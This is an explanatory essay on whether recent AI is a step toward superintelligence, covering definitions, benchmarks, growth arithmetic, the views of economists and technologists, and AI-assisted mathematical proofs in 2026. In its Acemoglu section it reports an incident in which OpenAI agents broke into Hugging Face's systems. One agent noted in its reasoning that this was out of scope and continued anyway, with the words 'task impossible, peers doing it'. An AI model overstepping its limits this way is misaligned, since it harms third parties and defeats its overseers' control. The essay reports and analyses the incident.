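# Is AI a Step Toward Superintelligence? The Claims and the Economic Case Against Near-Term Forecasts

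## What is superintelligence, and what would count as a step toward it?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field, including research and invention. Many people who build AI think that recent systems are steps toward it, and some expect it within one to three years. Many economists and some technologists doubt that timetable, or doubt that the economy would change as fast as the technology. They point out that systems with excellent test scores still fail at much real work, and that large gains on single tasks have so far produced small gains in measured productivity. The two sides disagree partly over the evidence and partly because "a step toward superintelligence" can mean several different things.

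### Superintelligence, AGI and the intelligence explosion

The idea of superintelligence goes back at least to the British statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He also thought the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, a view Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The machine did not arrive by then, which counts against Good's timing but has little bearing on his argument about machines designing machines.

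Many later writers start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, he tentatively applied the word to an intellect that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". His earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made the comparison more specific, requiring an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity. He added that companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they do many things worse than one person; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

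Some researchers now set a much higher bar. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. By this standard, an AI could be smarter than every individual physicist and still not qualify if it achieved less than the whole profession does in a decade.

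Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence: AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Definitions of it differ. OpenAI's is economic, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The same paper cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI is reached when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead takes a well-educated adult as the standard and gives AI systems the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give people. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" scheme, as summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grades general systems against skilled adults across most tasks: "Competent" means the 50th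 percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A system could meet one of these definitions and still be years from meeting another, so an announcement of AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Innovation is a better sign of superintelligence than speed or test scores, though it is much harder to measure. On most tests the examiner already knows the answers, so full marks show that a system can do what some people can already do. Speed has a similar limit. An AI that closes a company's accounts in a minute saves a week of work without advancing accounting. Bostrom's book distinguishes an intellect that does what a human does but faster from one that does things humans cannot do in practice. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, calls these "speed" and "quality" superintelligence, and adds a "collective"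 kind made of many smaller intellects working together. To exceed human innovation, an AI would have to produce theorems, medicines or designs that the best people had not produced and could not readily have produced. I think the boundary between speed and innovation is blurry, because a research group that did a century of ordinary thinking in a month would surely find something new.

Good's argument depends on this kind of ability, because better AI is an invention. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps speeding up without a matching rise in outside inputs, such as human researchers and computer chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes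 it as years of advances squeezed into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can occur without an explosion, because progress slows down again if the difficulty of finding each new improvement grows faster than the AI systems' research ability.

Superhuman skill in one field is weak evidence of a step toward superintelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go in 2016, but Genewein and colleagues don't count it as superintelligence because it was superhuman in only one domain. Better evidence would be one system that improves across many fields at once and produces results that specialists judge to be new. AI that did a large share of the research behind its own successor would also be a step, because it would make later steps come sooner.

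### Four claims

People who call recent AI a step toward superintelligence may be making any of these claims:

1. AI is already superhuman at some tasks.
2. Current methods lead to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will arrive within a few years.
4. AI will soon transform the economy.

AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the "Levels of AGI" table, which lists AlphaFold as superhuman in its narrow field. But AlphaFold cannot plan a clinical trial, and if every AI method produced only specialists like this, current methods would never lead to superintelligence.

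Suppose instead that the methods do generalise, and that some descendant of today's systems will outdo every biologist at everything biologists do. That might still take until 2060 if each advance needs far more computing power than the one before. If it happened in 2029 and the system immediately designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease, doctors would still have to give the drug to patients and wait to see whether they declined, regulators would have to read the results, and somebody would have to build the factory. The economy would therefore look much the same for some years after superintelligence arrived.

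Researchers disagree about how long those years would last. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI that can replace human research labour to compress decades of technological development into years or months. Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

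The economy could also change a great deal without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends in hardware and software hold. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. At such prices, firms could hand over a lot of office work to systems no cleverer than today's.

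### How researchers measure AI progress

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks might be mathematics problems with known answers or software bugs to fix. A benchmark cannot distinguish between models when they all score near zero or near 100 percent. Researchers call the second case saturation. Benchmark points are also not units of ability. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is not 50 percent better at mathematics than someone who scores four.

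The time horizon measures AI ability in working time instead of points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI is predicted to have a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. An AI with a 50 percent horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours, though the AI itself may need only minutes. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses software tasks, so the figure does not necessarily apply to nursing or contract law. Long horizons are also less certain because there are few long tasks to test. Of the 228 tasks in the suite in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 take eight hours or longer.

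A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which draws on 41 benchmarks. Its statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, estimates a capability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a slope *a* for how sharply scores on that benchmark climb. The expected score is then

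score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

which comes to 50 percent when capability equals difficulty and flattens out toward 0 or 100 percent on either side. A model gains most by doing well on hard benchmarks. Epoch AI concedes that a single number over-simplifies, and the spacing of the scale depends on the model's assumptions, much as it does with IQ. Anthropic has its own version (AECI), built largely on internal benchmarks; according to an online reference page titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

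### Output, productivity and the arithmetic of growth

Economists measure output and productivity instead. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage increase after adjusting for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

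For example, suppose a translation firm's staff translate 1,000 pages a week, and with AI software they translate 1,100 in the same hours. Labour productivity has risen 10 percent. If the firm also enlarged its stock of equipment by 15 percent to run the software, and capital earns a third of its income, economists would credit 5 percentage points of the gain to capital (a third of 15) and the other 5 to TFP. New technology usually appears in TFP, along with measurement error and anything else the accounts don't cover. If the firm's customers switch to a free chatbot, their payments drop out of GDP even though they still get their translations.

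Growth rates mislead people because they compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) therefore suggest first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly growth rate. If income multiplies by *M* over 15 years, the growth rate *g* must satisfy (1 + g)^15 = M. Doubling income requires g = 2^(1/15) − 1, or about 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise requires g = 10^(1/15) − 1, or about 16.6 percent.

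| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the current rate) | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same level. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent growth in each of the remaining ten years, and a tenfold rise requires nearly 25 percent. Moll and Imas rightly call growth of 4 or 5 percent massive, even though it sounds like a sceptic's estimate.

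Both say that they are extremely bullish on AI and that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they reject the inference that economic growth will therefore exceed 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. Their economic case is against the claim that AI will soon transform the economy, at least in the explosive form that some technologists predict.

The economic case also bears on the claim that superintelligence will arrive within a few years, though less directly. AI research depends on experiments that take time and computing power, so it may run into the same bottlenecks as other work. Some sceptics add that if AI were close to replacing skilled people, its effect on economic output should be more visible by now. Economists mostly do not address the other two claims. Few dispute that AI is superhuman at some tasks, and whether current methods can eventually lead to superintelligence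 is a machine learning question that cannot be settled with GDP figures.

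## Who says recent AI is a step toward superintelligence, and who disagrees?

Technologists and economists appear on both sides of the dispute over superintelligence. One well-known economics writer thinks AI has already surpassed human intelligence, while a Turing Award winner thinks language models are the wrong way to do that. Several people who expect astonishing AI also expect fairly ordinary economic growth, and at least two expect the reverse.

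### People who expect it soon

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Quartz explains the phrase as millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates, work at machine speed and coordinate flawlessly. Such systems would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. If they coordinated that well, they might also meet Google DeepMind's higher standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts.

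Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow down. He thinks AI systems have begun to help build their successors, though they still need people to do it, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026). He also warned that within six to 12 months, powerful AI agents with goals their makers did not intend could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. His position had not softened by the end of November, when he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a legal waiting period before a new model may work on the next one.

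OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark all expect superintelligence soon. Altman agreed in September that the industry needs to "pace the frontier". Clark's newsletter *Import AI 473* (2026) refers to "the next phase of the AI takeoff" as though the takeoff had already begun.

Some of these insiders predict very fast economic growth. Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas of an economy that doubles every year. Over 15 years, 15 percent growth would multiply income by about eight, and 30 percent growth by about 51. Yearly doubling would multiply it by nearly 33,000, so growth at that rate could only last a short time.

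Anthropic's economists have published a model that shows what the 15 percent figure requires. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks and asks how many of them AI can do, how well, and how quickly firms hand them over. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* gives the three scenarios:

| Scenario | Main assumption | US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | AI matters about as much as the internet did | 1.6% higher |
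| Substantial | AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself, and firms adopt it very fast | 32.4% higher |

Only the extreme scenario reaches growth of 15 percent a year, and it also assumes that AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Anthropic does not present this scenario as a prediction. Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October that its result sounded far-fetched but followed from the technology continuing to improve. In the middle row, even AI that can do half of all knowledge work produces a gain of 8.3 percent. Spread evenly over five years, that adds about 1.6 percentage points to yearly growth, which leaves growth in Anthropic's model far short of 10 percent.

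Other forecasts are lower still. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, guessed in September that AI would roughly double American growth to 4 percent the following year, "maybe even more", according to The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year*. The Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve both project growth of less than 2 percent a year for the next decade, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* (April 2026).

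### Already here, and incremental

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, argued in July 2026 that AGI or superintelligence, "or whatever you want to call it, is certainly here". He cited AI systems solving open problems in mathematics, but also noted how little daily life had changed. He quoted the investor Clifford Sosin, who suggests talking to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and asking who is smarter. Sosin thinks the model is, and that superintelligence has turned out to be "kind of incremental".

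This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, because ten clever friends are not the best humans in almost every field. Smith also says that people can still find mental tasks they do better than machines. So he and Amodei could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether superintelligence already exists.

Smith also considers a deeper explanation for the quiet, that intelligence may have diminishing returns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, which barely matters once the ball is nearly a sphere. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many real-world tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance limits how well anyone can do. Nobody, however clever, can expect to predict more than half of fair coin tosses correctly. Their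 view is easier to test than Chollet's because they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

Even if they are right about elections, a limit on how well one mind can do a task does not limit how many minds there are. Smith says data centres can multiply cognitive work in a way that human birth rates cannot. He adds that AI might gather know-how that nobody has written down. For chipmaking machines, the German firm Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that one the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Smith thinks no single employee knows how the firm does it, because the knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among the staff. AI fed by cameras and sensors might collect these tricks and test new ones. He also suggests AI could exploit regularities in nature too diffuse for a person to grasp, much as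 language models handle grammar that linguists never reduced to simple laws. These are conjectures, but they explain how Smith can consider AI incremental today and still expect large productivity gains later.

### Fast AI with slow growth, and the reverse

Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but reject forecasts of growth above 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years. Outside economics, the political writer Richard Hanania takes a similar view in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He separates the prediction that AI would get much better very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, and asks where the growth and the job losses are. That is a fair challenge to anyone who predicted them by now, but a weaker one to people who dated the transformation to 2028 or later.

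Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu hold nearly the opposite combination of views. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, they put AGI at 2045 or later and dismissed the intelligence explosion, yet expected explosive economic growth. Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines became far more powerful, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities all had to change alongside them.

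Bottlenecks are also central to Moll and Imas's case, but the two pairs differ over what happens to them. Growth can become explosive without a sudden leap in machine intelligence if AI eventually takes over the slow complementary work too, but if some of that work can't be automated, it holds back the rest.

### Acemoglu, Gans and distorted intelligence

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, doubts the economic forecasts for AI and, more unusually, its intelligence. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation, he estimated that AI would fully take over less than 5 percent of work in the next ten years. His newer argument, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), carried by The Korea Times, is about how companies train their models.

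In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The scores measure things like user approval, finished tasks and benchmark results. Acemoglu says companies keep using this method to readjust the weights (the internal numbers that determine behaviour) of an entire general model for one specialty after another, instead of building separate tools for law or coding. Each round may add a skill but also damage the model's behaviour elsewhere in ways nobody can foresee. He suspects the result is a "brittle house of cards" that fails more often as people demand more of it.

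Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside its intended scope, then justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". Acemoglu sees the agents as highly capable systems that lack working controls to direct or stop them, while many people saw a powerful AI that wanted to take control from humans.

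Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote *Prediction Machines*, answered Acemoglu in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Gans agrees that people at the companies choose what a model optimises, and that their choices can be biased or badly specified. But he thinks Acemoglu sets up a false choice between superintelligence and distorted intelligence, because these are cases of "super AND distorted intelligence". He traces the worry to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips with great skill and disastrous results.

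Gans has the stronger argument here. An agent that breaks into another company's servers to complete an impossible task has shown both poor judgement and considerable ability. Acemoglu's contrast between superintelligence and distorted intelligence depends on how he defines intelligence. In the post that Gans was answering, Acemoglu wrote that plants and insects also pursue goals, and that intelligence is general-purpose, holistic and typically well adapted to its environment. A badly aimed system is less intelligent by that definition, but only more dangerous by Bostrom's.

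Acemoglu's claim about training is more interesting because evidence could count against it. If training a model in each new specialty makes it worse at other things, broad progress should falter as companies add specialties. So far, scores in mathematics, coding and computer use have risen together, which is some evidence against his claim. He could reply that benchmarks are the kind of narrow measure he distrusts, and he concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

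Acemoglu and Gans also disagree over remedies. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to narrow applications, each with carefully chosen measures of success. Gans objects that these limits would stop most people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He would rather deal with failures as they appear, as societies do with flawed people. He admits a personal stake, since his own start-up would probably not survive strict rules.

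### The wrong road, or a very long one

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more basic objection. He thinks that language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, will not reach human-level intelligence no matter how large they get, and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. If he is right, better language models may be useful products without being steps toward superintelligence. They could still contribute indirectly, though, by helping researchers find the better method.

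The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is also doubtful. He called *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". OpenAI announced such a solution in September 2026, but mathematicians have yet to validate the proof.

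Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. By December, new coding agents had impressed him so much that he described an earthquake hitting his profession, as W. F. Twyman recounts in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* He could be amazed by these tools and still expect AGI around 2035, so his reaction doesn't show that he changed his forecast.

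Ramez Naam accepts that AI is impressive but disputes the charts that forecasters extrapolate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is widening.

| Who | On AI | On the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Clark | Superintelligence soon | Growth of 10 percent or more is possible |
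| Smith, Sosin | In effect already here | Little change so far, perhaps a lot later |
| Moll, Imas | Capabilities are exploding | Growth stays below 10 percent for 10 to 15 years |
| Erdil, Besiroglu (2025) | AGI in 2045 or later | Explosive growth |
| Acemoglu | Impressive but distorted | Slow, limited effects |
| LeCun | Language models are the wrong route | No forecast considered here |

### How good have the forecasts been?

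AI has a long history of bad forecasts. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists these and many more, but because it collects mainly failed predictions, it can't show how often forecasters are wrong.

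Recent forecasts, however, have tended to underestimate AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18.

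| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

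Todd's own forecasts in the table were bolder than most. Even *AI 2027*, which many people considered wild, predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario was too fast in other respects, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

He blames part of the error on how people read benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, a rise from 2 to 4 percent takes a capability gain of about 0.71 (divided by the benchmark's slope), and a rise from 10 to 20 percent takes about 0.81. A rise from 10 to 12 percent takes only 0.20. Someone who watches a model go from 2 to 4 percent and then expects steady progress to take it from 10 to 12 is unknowingly predicting that progress will slow by more than two-thirds.

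These misses are less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated the chance that the faster pace would last. That mistake alone would make forecasts of mathematics, coding and revenue all too low. Todd also chose the comparisons himself and had his own published forecast to defend, though he is frank about where it failed.

Forecasters did better in a separate survey about 2025, though they still greatly underestimated progress on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecast with the actual result on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40 percent and the best score was 40.7. On Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the forecast was 62 percent and the best score was 82. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60 percent.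 Epoch AI judged this fairly close to the best known score of 66.3, but later corrected that score to 72.6, which doubled the error.

An Open Philanthropy analysis found that participants in an earlier tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, underestimated benchmark progress and, to a lesser extent, overestimated economic indicators. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and were right. Technologists' forecasts of AI progress and economists' forecasts of growth were both accurate over these 18 months.

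None of this tests forecasts of superintelligence itself, because every date worth arguing about is still in the future. Forecasters also revise their dates. The AI Futures Project moved its estimate for superintelligence later, to 2034, at the end of 2025, and by November 2026 it had moved its timeline earlier again. Computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readders to forecast ranges they were 90 percent sure of. In his 2025 review, he found that the ranges for one question were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right, whatever the answer. He saw the same overconfidence among people who expected AGI soon and people who did not.

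### Do the forecasters' financial interests matter?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and investors pushed them 17 percent above the offer price. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) raises the suspicion that people who call AI world-changing may be exaggerating to get funding or stay relevant. Even warnings can work as advertising, because a product that might escape human control sounds powerful. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading when Amodei announced his speed limit on self-improving AI.

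A motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a company would announce that superintelligence is near 90 percent of the time if it were true, and 80 percent of the time if it were not. An investor who had put the chance at 30 percent should raise it to about 33 percent after hearing the announcement. The announcement is very weak evidence for the claim, and it would be evidence against it only if companies made such announcements more often when they were false than when they were true.

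Statements deserve more weight when the speaker sacrifices something to back them. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compares the 14 days to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when he wants the car stopped. A smaller sacrifice is weaker evidence of what Anthropic believes.

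Some of the alarm comes from people with less to gain. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives, as Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reports. Hinton left Google in 2023. Interest may still colour the views of insiders as a group: in a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts expected more growth from AI than economists did, which the investment writer Joachim Klement attributes partly to "talking your own book" in *How fast is AI going to develop?*

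Todd's comparison offers a rough way to correct for that. If products that company leaders promise in six months take six to 18, a listener could stretch the leaders' other dates by the same factor, so that superintelligence "in two years" becomes two to six years. But the six-month promises were about products that staff had already begun to build. The right correction could be much larger here, because nobody has begun to build a superintelligence in that sense.

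## Do recent results in mathematics and science exceed human innovation?

In 2026 AI systems solved, or helped people solve, mathematical problems that had been open for up to 167 years. This is the best evidence so far that AI can out-invent people. Proving a theorem that generations of specialists could not prove is a discovery by any ordinary standard. It is less clear how much the AI contributed to each discovery, and whether a system that can make such discoveries in mathematics can make them in other fields.

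### How software checks a proof

Most of these results came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel starts from a few axioms and rejects any step that does not follow. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

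People still have to check that the statement in the Lean file is the intended theorem and that the written paper makes the same argument as the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a school-level example of a written proof that differs from its Lean version. A user gave a chatbot a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's proof was still wrong.

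### From the Jacobian conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, which send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof With Anthropic AI* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in July that he had worked out with Claude's help. The counterexample covers three dimensions and above, so it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts the problem as resolved with AI help. Checking a counterexample like this hardly requires Lean, since ordinary algebra software can compute the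 determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same point.

OpenAI's result of 8 September is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. In suitable units they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is any outside force. The term Δu represents viscosity, which smooths the motion, and the second equation means that the fluid does not compress. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and a vortex narrows and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. This is statement C of the four in the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description,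 and a proof of any one of them would settle the problem.

About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, gave different statements to different groups of agents, and passed useful ideas between the groups. They also moved agents from other problems after a smaller team of agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

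Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had made a larger contribution years before. They worked out how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Their method left an irregular outside force, which still had to be made smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Mathematics Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had also proved a forced version of the Euler result with AI help, and OpenAI began its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work.

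The Lean check gives mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't establish that the proof in OpenAI's paper is correct. Bastounis and colleagues found a step where the paper needs four extra derivatives and the Lean code needs five, and another where the two arguments are quite different. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrite part of the argument so that people can follow it, and they call OpenAI's work a major advance. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the oscillating pulses that complete the construction.

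Many people would find it more surprising if a fluid could blow up with no outside force. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed this in a 79-page paper on 20 November. Nobody outside their team had checked the paper when Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* appeared, and they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

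OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 6 October, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. (Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, counts 719.) The same unreleased model produced them, and one claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

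Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for equations that physicists already use successfully. Five outside physicists confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code matches the problem, though they don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the result a very important milestone. But it builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished that work by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. If he's right, AI did skilled work that people could have done. He sees no similar starting point for the other half, the "mass gap", and guesses that a solution is far off.

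The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of these problems. Prime numbers become rarer at a known average rate, and the hypothesis implies that they stray from that average as little as possible. Formally, the hypothesis is that every "non-trivial" zero of the Riemann zeta function lies on the line of complex numbers with real part ½. On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of 17 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude in about six weeks.

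The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that Alpöge's code compiles and proves exactly that statement. Several independent checkers also accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept a false proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT documented the checks, including one showing that the main theorems rely on only three standard axioms.

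The Clay Institute still lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, as IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo* notes. This is weak evidence against the proof, because the institute requires publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard put his confidence at 98 or 99 percent.

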